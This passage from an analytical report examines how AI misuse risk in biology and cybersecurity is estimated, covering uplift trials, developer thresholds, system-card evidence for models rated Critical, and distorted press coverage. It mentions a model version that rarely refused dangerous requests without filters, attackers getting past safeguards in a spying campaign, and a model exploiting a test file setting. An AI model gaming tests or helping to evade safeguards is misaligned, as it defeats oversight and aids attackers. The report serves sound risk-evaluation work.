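| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This might suggest that experts put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline.

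That conclusion treats a component score as evidence about harm, and the experts' own answers are a reason to be cautious about it. They rated the risk about as high when AI passed a written test as when it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is a far more direct step towards an attack. They seem to have assumed that a model able to pass the test would have many other abilities too. This was reasonable if they were picturing the AI of the 2030s, but o3 reached that score much earlier and may not have had those other abilities.

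The Active Site trial then tested part of that assumption by giving novices such models, and found no significant benefit on its main measure. The 77 experts and forecasters who had predicted the trial's result also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, and 65 of them did so again once they knew the result. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

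This is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but the trial was relevant to only part of the risk they were estimating, which included laboratory accidents and attacks by experts as well as attacks by novices. When they imagined a later trial in which models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. An increase of that size would result if a third of the original risk came from people whose chances of success rose fivefold and the rest of the risk stayed the same.

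The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen both the trial result and each other's estimates, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group rather than from better evidence.

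*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calculates the risk from six separate terms instead of estimating the total directly. The model covers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Its main scenario assumes that a randomised trial has found that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help with planning. Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages, and even at the higher risk, about 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic.

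The estimate of 14,000 has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a lower median of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but the model they reviewed already contained Righetti's numbers, which may have drawn their own estimates closer.

The scenario depends on a trial result, so later evidence can show whether it has happened. The Active Site trial makes a gain that large unlikely for mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show whether graduates using a model from late 2026 would gain that much.

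### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to connect scores to harm more systematically in cybersecurity, beginning with one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They described CTFs from Cybench and asked how the chance would change if the group had help from a model that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. The average estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve even the hardest tasks, but individual experts disagreed widely. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question.

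*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on Cybench had reached about 93% by July 2026. A model roughly like the hypothetical one therefore existed by then, but the 40–65% range is still a guess that a handful of people made beforehand.

SaferAI then built models of nine complete types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated four quantities for each one:

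- the number of attackers
- how often each attacker tries
- the chance that an attempt succeeds, broken down into steps
- the damage from each success

The experts estimated each quantity without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks. A computer simulation then drew values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for total harm. Expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across all the cases, so a study that measured only the chance of success would miss much of it.

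Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one type of attack, ransomware against small businesses. Even that took nine experts, each making about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware case, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37.

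Some of the surprising results probably come from the method. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would mislead or slow down attackers. Claude also often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The largest increase was in phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that result must rest mostly on Claude's prior assumptions about AI and phishing rather than the benchmark scores.

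Murray, Quarks and colleagues list most of these weaknesses and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. This is sensible when the differences between cases are large, but the two apparent falls show that even the direction of an effect can be an artefact. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high, the first when the AI is well guarded and the second when defenders adapt.

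Anterola and colleagues add a term for access. They multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for a model anyone can use through a public service, lower for a restricted model, and potentially higher for one with downloadable weights. By their central estimate, a developer of a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public release's level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. The evidence about attackers' success comes partly from The Last Ones, an undefended cyber range. They give no estimate for biology because they judged the evidence too thin.

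### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

The models above rely on experts to say how much a given score would help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating their uplift ratio *U* from trials instead:

*U* = β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

Each *B* is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight calculated from earlier trials with people. Once researchers had the weights, they could predict a new model's uplift from its scores within days. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying.

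This would replace guesses with data, but far too little exists so far. The models' scores can't explain why uplift was large in the computer-based biology trial and unclear in the laboratory, so each kind of task would need its own weights and its own series of trials. At METR's suggested pace of two trials a year, ten data points would take five years, and many of today's benchmarks would be saturated long before then.

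Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. At the success rate of Active Site's control group, detecting a fivefold improvement with that probability would take roughly 55 people in each group, fewer than that trial had. But the right cut-off depends on the other terms in the formula. If thousands of people are already trying, a twofold improvement could be serious. Researchers therefore need at least a rough model of the risk before deciding how large a trial should be.

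### Checking the estimates

These calculations are useful mainly because they make disagreements specific. Someone who thinks SaferAI's estimates are too high because defenders will adapt can change that term and see how much it matters. That is harder to do with a claim that an AI model provides "significant" help. But the assumptions can still be wrong, and the calculations can leave out something important. Most of them treat their terms as independent, for example, although a more profitable attack would attract more attackers and give defenders a reason to spend more.

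Total losses are a poor check on the results. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is too wide to detect an extra $67 billion. Narrower counts that authorities collect in the same way every month, such as Japan's breach reports, are more promising. Comparing them with a forecast of how many breaches to expect with and without AI could at least show that the forecast was clearly wrong.

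Trials can check the chance of success separately from the other terms in a risk estimate, and this has already exposed two forecasting errors in biology. Experts underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test, and forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. These errors push an estimate of total risk in opposite directions and could partly cancel out. The total could then look accurate even though both terms were wrong, but only until one of them changed.

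## How developers report the evidence

Developers rely on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because estimates of total harm are too uncertain to settle the question. They publish their conclusions about each model, usually in a *system card*, a safety report that accompanies the release. The meaning of a conclusion depends on what the threshold requires, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different kinds of thresholds.

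### What the thresholds require

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI applies the two levels in its policy, the Preparedness Framework, which are called High and Critical. The other thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, an *exploit* is a working way to use a flaw, and a *hardened* system has extra protection against attack.

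| Threshold | What the model can do | Kind of evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known threats | Uplift, with no comparator named |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert develop a dangerous "novel threat vector", or complete the whole engineering cycle by itself | Uplift or end-to-end completion |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Ability or end-to-end completion |
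| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use one | Uplift, with no comparator named |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop one | Uplift, compared with the best models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, biology and related weapons | Give attackers with low to medium resources uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift, compared with no generative AI |
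| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm on that scale | Uplift, compared with no generative AI |

OpenAI's cyber threshold is about what a model can do by itself, so tests of the model alone can show that it has the ability. Google DeepMind's threshold is about the harm a model adds, which those tests can't measure. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, without either company making a mistake.

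The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic still reports cyber results. In June 2026, for example, it said that Claude Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Readers can compare the models, but the policy sets no score that would require stronger protections.

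A fixed comparator, such as the models of 2023, lets developers see how small increases add up across releases. If each of six successive models made attackers 30% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the total increase would be nearly fivefold. Google DeepMind's policy uses a fixed comparator for its thresholds but allows a second comparison when the company decides on a release. If another developer's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Each release can add little risk by this second comparison even if the models together add a great deal.

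### The Critical cyber decision

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of promising internal results, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later.

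A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions, and OpenAI's public explanation matches the first, which concerns exploits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than the formal condition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" and no human intervention. OpenAI doesn't claim in the explanation that Astra has carried out a whole attack on an organisation.

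Some of the evidence comes from tests on flaws that people had already found. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 such flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra received a description of each flaw and the change that had fixed it. Its score combines its progress across five attempts. OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one.

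To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. The second version is better evidence of skill, but each task still begins with a flaw that someone else had discovered.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, is closer to the threshold because all but one of its 22 targets contain zero-days. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. The targets are separate pieces of software in isolated environments, so each success covers one part of an attack.

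The strongest evidence comes from long tests against a widely used, hardened browser and a widely used, hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours, it had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra found within 12 hours how to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's two descriptions of this exploit differ on whether it combined several flaws or used only one.

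These results satisfy most of the first condition. The flaws were unknown, the software was real and hardened, and people contributed almost nothing to the research. But OpenAI describes two successes without giving the number of targets or runs, so readers cannot calculate a success rate, and two systems fall short of the "many" in the condition. An exploit is also just one stage of an attack. Nobody was defending these machines, and the operating-system exploit is useful only to someone who already has an account.

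In tests by the security lab Irregular, Astra also solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges, including zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. On CyScenarioBench, which tests longer operations, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. The CyScenarioBench results are evidence that Astra can complete operations from start to finish, but the settings were simulated.

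Irregular found that Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. Irregular may have meant better-protected systems, or OpenAI's long runs with many agents may have shown more of what Astra can do.

Taken together, the evidence strongly suggests that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems. OpenAI had to judge whether several counts as the "many" in its threshold. OpenAI was sensible to treat the threshold as met, because waiting for more examples would have delayed safeguards for a model that had already broken into the current version of a major browser. The threshold doesn't require evidence of uplift, and none of this evidence measures it.

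OpenAI gave the next models the same rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology on 17 November. Two weeks later, AISI published the Zero Energy results, which are the closest public evidence on the threshold's second condition. GPT-6.2 Astra completed a full attack on a protected network, though it started inside the network and nobody responded to the attack. AISI didn't report testing GPT-6.2 Sol, so the results can't establish whether that model could do the same.

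### Two kinds of judgement in biology

OpenAI bases its biology ratings on very different reasoning. The GPT-6 Astra card says that the company is "precautionarily" treating the model as High, based mainly on four tests made up of written questions. OpenAI set an indicative threshold for each test. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the score that only a fifth of experts exceeded. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score a test-taker would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

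| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA, open-ended) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct, which gives an upper limit on its ability, and above two if they count as wrong. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra refused 16. Excluding those would give it 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. The result here therefore doesn't depend on counting refusals as correct, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

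All four tests measure component success, whereas the High threshold concerns uplift to novices. OpenAI connects the two by hypothesizing that practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. This is plausible, but the Active Site trial gives reason to doubt that good answers are enough to get novices past that obstacle. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". It hasn't shown that novices can do more with Astra than without it, so the rating is best read as a decision about safeguards.

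To decide whether to treat Astra as Critical in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts experimental results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

| Prediction test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.60 | 0.53 |
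| Function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interaction between viruses and host cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The definition of Critical involves helping an expert develop a new threat or completing the whole engineering cycle, and these tests measure neither. The tests support the conclusion only if an expert would need the model to be good at such predictions. An expert might use specialised software for the predictions and ask the model for ideas or help with planning. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set and are preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts on three of them, but it doesn't explain why a score of 0.59 on the protein test would be reassuring and 0.61 would not.

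A low score can be misleading. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. It scored 0%, while random guessing would average 20%. A score that far below chance probably reflects the format of the answers more than knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from the name of a file setting that only one candidate was correct.

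Outside tests of the next model also suggest little change in this area. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also found that an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when its separate filters were switched off. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Every version with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only with full safeguards would have missed the problem.

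OpenAI has begun to test its models on larger pieces of biological work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow involving harmless organisms the model could carry out by itself. The laboratory was simulated, so even complete success would not show that the model could do the physical work.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's judgements

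Anthropic says a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. CB-2 is its threshold for novel weapons. In June, Anthropic said that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it said of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The September statement needs stronger evidence, even if the safeguards are identical, because it is a claim about the model rather than a decision to take precautions.

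Anthropic judged that neither model reached CB-2. It called the June decision "much less clear" than those for earlier models and held the September one "with some uncertainty". In June it also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". To reach CB-2, a model would have to let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model below CB-2 can therefore still give experts significant uplift.

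Anthropic revised the wording of the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, shortly before the June decision. Differences between that decision and earlier ones may therefore reflect the new wording as well as the change in models.

The September conclusion depends heavily on people's assessments. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, points out that Anthropic relied mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If nine experts all found the model unhelpful, it could still help up to 28% of similar experts, at the usual 95% confidence level. With three experts, the figure is 63%. An expert's detailed comments are more informative than a yes or no, but so few people can't represent the range of specialists a real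 programme might recruit.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind said it assessed cyber risk partly by modelling how much an AI system could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. This measure fits an uplift threshold better than a raw test score does, because a reduction in cost is relative to attacks carried out without the system. But turning test scores into estimated savings still takes expert judgement, as Google DeepMind's earlier study of attack bottlenecks showed.

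Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* below its main ones, to warn it if a model might reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates more closely and prepares a response plan. It may then strengthen safeguards or, if the model still seems far from the main threshold, raise the alert threshold. An alert therefore doesn't mean that the model has provided dangerous uplift.

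### What "cannot rule out" means

When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it is describing the limits of its evidence. The model may have the capability, or the tests may be too weak to show that it doesn't.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous capability. A warning test flags 95% of the models that have it and 30% of those that don't. If the test flags a model, the chance that it has the capability rises from 10% to 26%. The model probably lacks the capability, but the developer can't rule it out. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to about 0.8%, which might be low enough to rule it out. A warning test that rarely misses real danger will usually raise many false alarms.

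Acting on such a warning can still be right, because missing a real capability could be far worse than the expense and the inconvenience to some users of extra safeguards for a harmless model. OpenAI took this approach in August. It paused activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began wider monitoring, then gathered the evidence behind its September decision. The later finding doesn't mean that the August statement had already shown the capability, since further tests could have produced evidence against it.

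Anthropic made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the company's own trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the level of risk that required stronger protections, so it activated them without concluding that the model had reached that level. The Active Site trial, which included Claude Opus 4, later found no significant effect on the core laboratory tasks, so Anthropic was right not to present better plans as proof of that level of risk.

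A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when, without further protections, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Most thresholds describe something a model can do, but this one also depends on how good the company's tests and arguments are, so a developer with better evidence of safety could place an identical model below it.

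Once a company has rated one model High as a precaution, it has little reason to spend money showing that the next one deserves the rating, since the safeguards are already in place. This is efficient for deciding whether to release a model, but a long series of High ratings can look like repeated confirmation when it may rest on one early judgement.

### When a failed test is reassuring

A rule-out claim holds only if a harmful project needs the missing skill and attackers can't get more out of the model than the testers did. GPT-5.6 is a recent example of how hard this is to confirm. OpenAI placed it below Critical because in testing it could find flaws and parts of exploits but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. GPT-5.6 Sol was later among the models involved in the Hugging Face breach. The breach shows that a model below the highest threshold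 can take part in a serious attack, and that failure in planned tests can't be treated as a limit on what happens elsewhere. It doesn't prove the rating wrong, since a more capable model was also involved and one company's servers are not "many" hardened systems.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies were reporting strong results, especially in biology and cybersecurity, without explaining why these results meant a model was safe. Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were, and that outsiders had too little information to judge by how much.

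As the opening section described, better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of Meta cyber tests from 5% to 100%. Part of the increase came from allowing several attempts, which would not help an attacker who gets only one. Even so, the model itself had not changed, and anyone who had used the 5% to argue that it was harmless would have been badly wrong.

Epoch AI's 2025 review of eight laboratories' biorisk evaluations found that most of the public tests were saturated or nearly so. High scores on them didn't establish that an amateur could make a weapon. More realistic evaluations, such as uplift trials and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, were more relevant, but laboratories published too few details for outsiders to judge them.

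Reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold for each main biology test, shows scores with and without refusals, and describes problems with the company's own benchmarks. It also states that the results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI used a version trained to be helpful with such requests, which removes one common cause of underestimation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed each rating from those included only for information.

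The conclusions have also changed since 2025, when the main dispute was over claims that models were below a threshold despite strong scores. Companies now accept that their leading models are above, or may be above, the lower biology thresholds, so better elicitation would not overturn those ratings. Stein-Perlman's objection still applies to the higher thresholds. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in biology using preliminary cut-offs for proxy tasks, and Anthropic ruled out CB-2 largely on the opinions of a few experts. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so its conclusion depends on the quality of its argument. Its policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, which is useful as long as the reviewers can see the evidence that the public can't.

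### Seven questions for any claim

The same questions can be asked of a company's rating, a government test or a report of an attack. The table applies them to five claims from this and earlier sections:

- **Browser:** GPT-6 Astra can exploit a hardened browser, according to OpenAI.
- **Network:** GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a protected network, according to AISI.
- **Virology:** GPT-6 Astra outscores most virologists, according to OpenAI.
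- **Laboratory:** Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant uplift on core tasks, according to Active Site.
- **Espionage:** Claude did most of the work in a spying campaign, according to Anthropic.

| Question | Browser | Network | Virology | Laboratory | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the task? | Finding flaws and building an exploit | Whole attack from inside | Answering questions | Three separate stages | Whole intrusions, with people making key decisions |
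| What setting? | Real software in a lab | Simulated network | Written test | Real laboratory, low-risk materials | Real organisations |
| Which comparator? | None | Other models, no people | Expert virologists | Novices with the internet | None |
| How many attempts? | Not stated | 12, all successful | 322 questions | 153 people | About 30 targets, "a handful" breached |
| What starting access? | Source code and research tools | Internal access, no login credentials | A full description of each problem | Equipment and materials supplied | None reported |
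| What defences? | The browser's own protections | Automated controls, nobody responding | Not applicable | Not applicable | The targets' ordinary defences |
| Were safeguards on? | Not stated for this test | Cyber safeguards off | Model could refuse; score also adjusted for refusals | Biology filters off | Yes, but the attackers got past them |

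## How public claims merge the evidence

Most people learn about a result from a headline, a government warning or a consultant's report, not from a system card or technical report. These public accounts rarely cover all seven questions. In four cases from 2026, the public version omitted a condition, which changed the meaning of the result. Three of these omissions made AI look more dangerous, and one made it look safer.

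| Case | Original result | Public version | What went missing | Decision or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Took over a weakly defended simulated network in 3 of 10 runs | AI hacked a corporate network | No company was attacked | Anthropic was already limiting access |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, usually in about 15 hours | AI needed five hours against people's five months | The months went into building the test | The NCSC called for patching within hours |
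| Active Site | No significant difference on the core tasks | Models don't help novices | The trial could have missed a doubling | OpenAI kept its precautionary rating |
| Booz Allen's index | One of 18 models completed an attack on a test network | Autonomous attack "has arrived" | The test and the real incident involved different models | Booz Allen called for more AI in attack and defence |

### The simulated network that became a company

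In April, AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The Decoder kept most of these limits in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, but claimed in a subheading that the model "can autonomously hack corporate networks". AI Learning Hub, a small news site, went further with the headline *Anthropic's Claude Just Became the First AI to Autonomously Hack a Corporate Network*. Both articles explain that the network was simulated, but someone who saw only the second headline would think that a company had been attacked.

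CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* makes a different mistake. It treats two of AISI's difficulty levels for capture-the-flag tasks, "technical non-expert" and "apprentice", as kinds of user, and reports that Mythos made both groups better at hacking and narrowed the gap between them. That is a claim about uplift, which the test didn't measure because no people took part.

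The same article also understated the model's performance. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, but the article reported that it averaged 24 steps in those three runs.

Anthropic had already limited the model to about 50 organisations before this coverage appeared, so the coverage did not cause the restriction. The Decoder thought AISI's results at least partly supported that decision. It also reported that critics compared the restriction to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 and suspected that the real reason was marketing or a shortage of computing power.

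Many real networks are weakly defended, so a model's occasional success in taking over such a network in a test is a good reason for the restriction, which gives defenders a head start. This holds even if no real company has been hacked.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

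The statement cites no evidence for this, and contains no test results, incidents, figures or model names. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published by New Zealand's NCSC, one signatory gave a slightly more specific reason, citing AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. The NCSC's guidance on Mythos Preview, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, attributes a central claim about the model's abilities to Anthropic.

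The agencies may have had better evidence than they published. According to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the British agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. But readers of the June statement can't tell whether "months" came from test scores, attacks the agencies had seen or the companies' forecasts.

It is also unclear what would happen within months. In the sentence quoted above, "months" seems to refer to the arrival of much stronger capabilities. Later in the statement, it refers to how quickly an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk go out of date. CyberScoop's news story on the warning said that models able to wreak havoc were months away from being publicly available, a prediction that isn't in the statement.

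One signatory had given a longer timescale five days earlier. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, expected hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These forecasts can all be right, since models may gain an ability long before attackers use it widely. But an organisation deciding whether to replace its old equipment this year or next needs to know whether "months" refers to models gaining the ability or to attackers using it widely.

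Events since June have mostly supported the warning, though it was so vague that it would have been hard to prove wrong. Within six months, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and two models had solved AISI's hardest range.

The agencies gave sound advice alongside the forecast. They told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, control access and rehearse their response to a breach. These steps also protect against human attackers, so most organisations would have benefited from them even if the forecast had been wrong by years.

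### Five hours and five months

The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest of the model's 12 runs on Zero Energy. Constantin used the same figure in a headline but gave the median in the article. In the Russian trade press, Antipov (2026) reported all 12 successes in the headline, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* ("Twelve attempts, twelve successes"), but the opening sentence compared five months of work on the network with five hours for the AI.

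People spent five months building the network, and the model spent far less time attacking it. Five months is about 3,650 hours, so the contrast suggests that the model was nearly 700 times as fast as people, but the ratio doesn't measure relative speed because the tasks were different.

The five months spent building the range do matter to evaluators, who have to keep producing new tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If a range takes five months to build and the best models reach the top of its scale within days, evaluators will struggle to replace it fast enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests to set safeguards, but it doesn't show how models compare with human hackers.

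### The NCSC's December advice

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI published its results. The advice kept several conditions that the headlines had dropped. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

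Some of the NCSC's advice has little to do with what AISI tested. Its first priority is the part of a network that faces the internet, where it wants organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and patch the rest within hours. Zero Energy provides almost no evidence about breaking in from outside, because the models started inside the network. It is more relevant to advice further down the NCSC's list, such as stronger login checks for accounts with special privileges.

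Other evidence supports the first priority better. Models have become much better at turning known flaws into working exploits, which leaves organisations less time to install a patch. The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn also relied on neglected weaknesses. The advice is good, but Zero Energy does not show why an organisation should patch within hours.

The NCSC also expects models with downloadable weights to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that they trail the leading models by four to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the gap stays the same, downloadable equivalents would arrive between January and mid-May.

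AISI's decision to test with safeguards off will then matter less. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the test fairly indicates what an equally capable open model could do.

### A small trial read as good news

The Active Site trial found no significant difference between novices with and without models on its core laboratory tasks. This result is easily shortened to "models don't help novices". Even the title of Rodriguez and colleagues' follow-up, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, implies that there was no uplift.

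The claim leaves out the word "significant". Suppose that before the trial, someone thought models were equally likely to have doubled a novice's odds of success or made no difference. Given how many people completed the core tasks, that person should still think there is about a 30% chance that models doubled the odds.

The shorter version also leaves out that the trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test people with laboratory training. Still, the trial was strong evidence against the large gain that most forecasters had expected, and treating it as worthless would be the opposite mistake.

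OpenAI kept its precautionary High rating for biology and didn't treat the result as proof of safety. This was reasonable because the trial didn't rule out a moderate benefit and the newer models were more capable.

### How a ranking became an arrival

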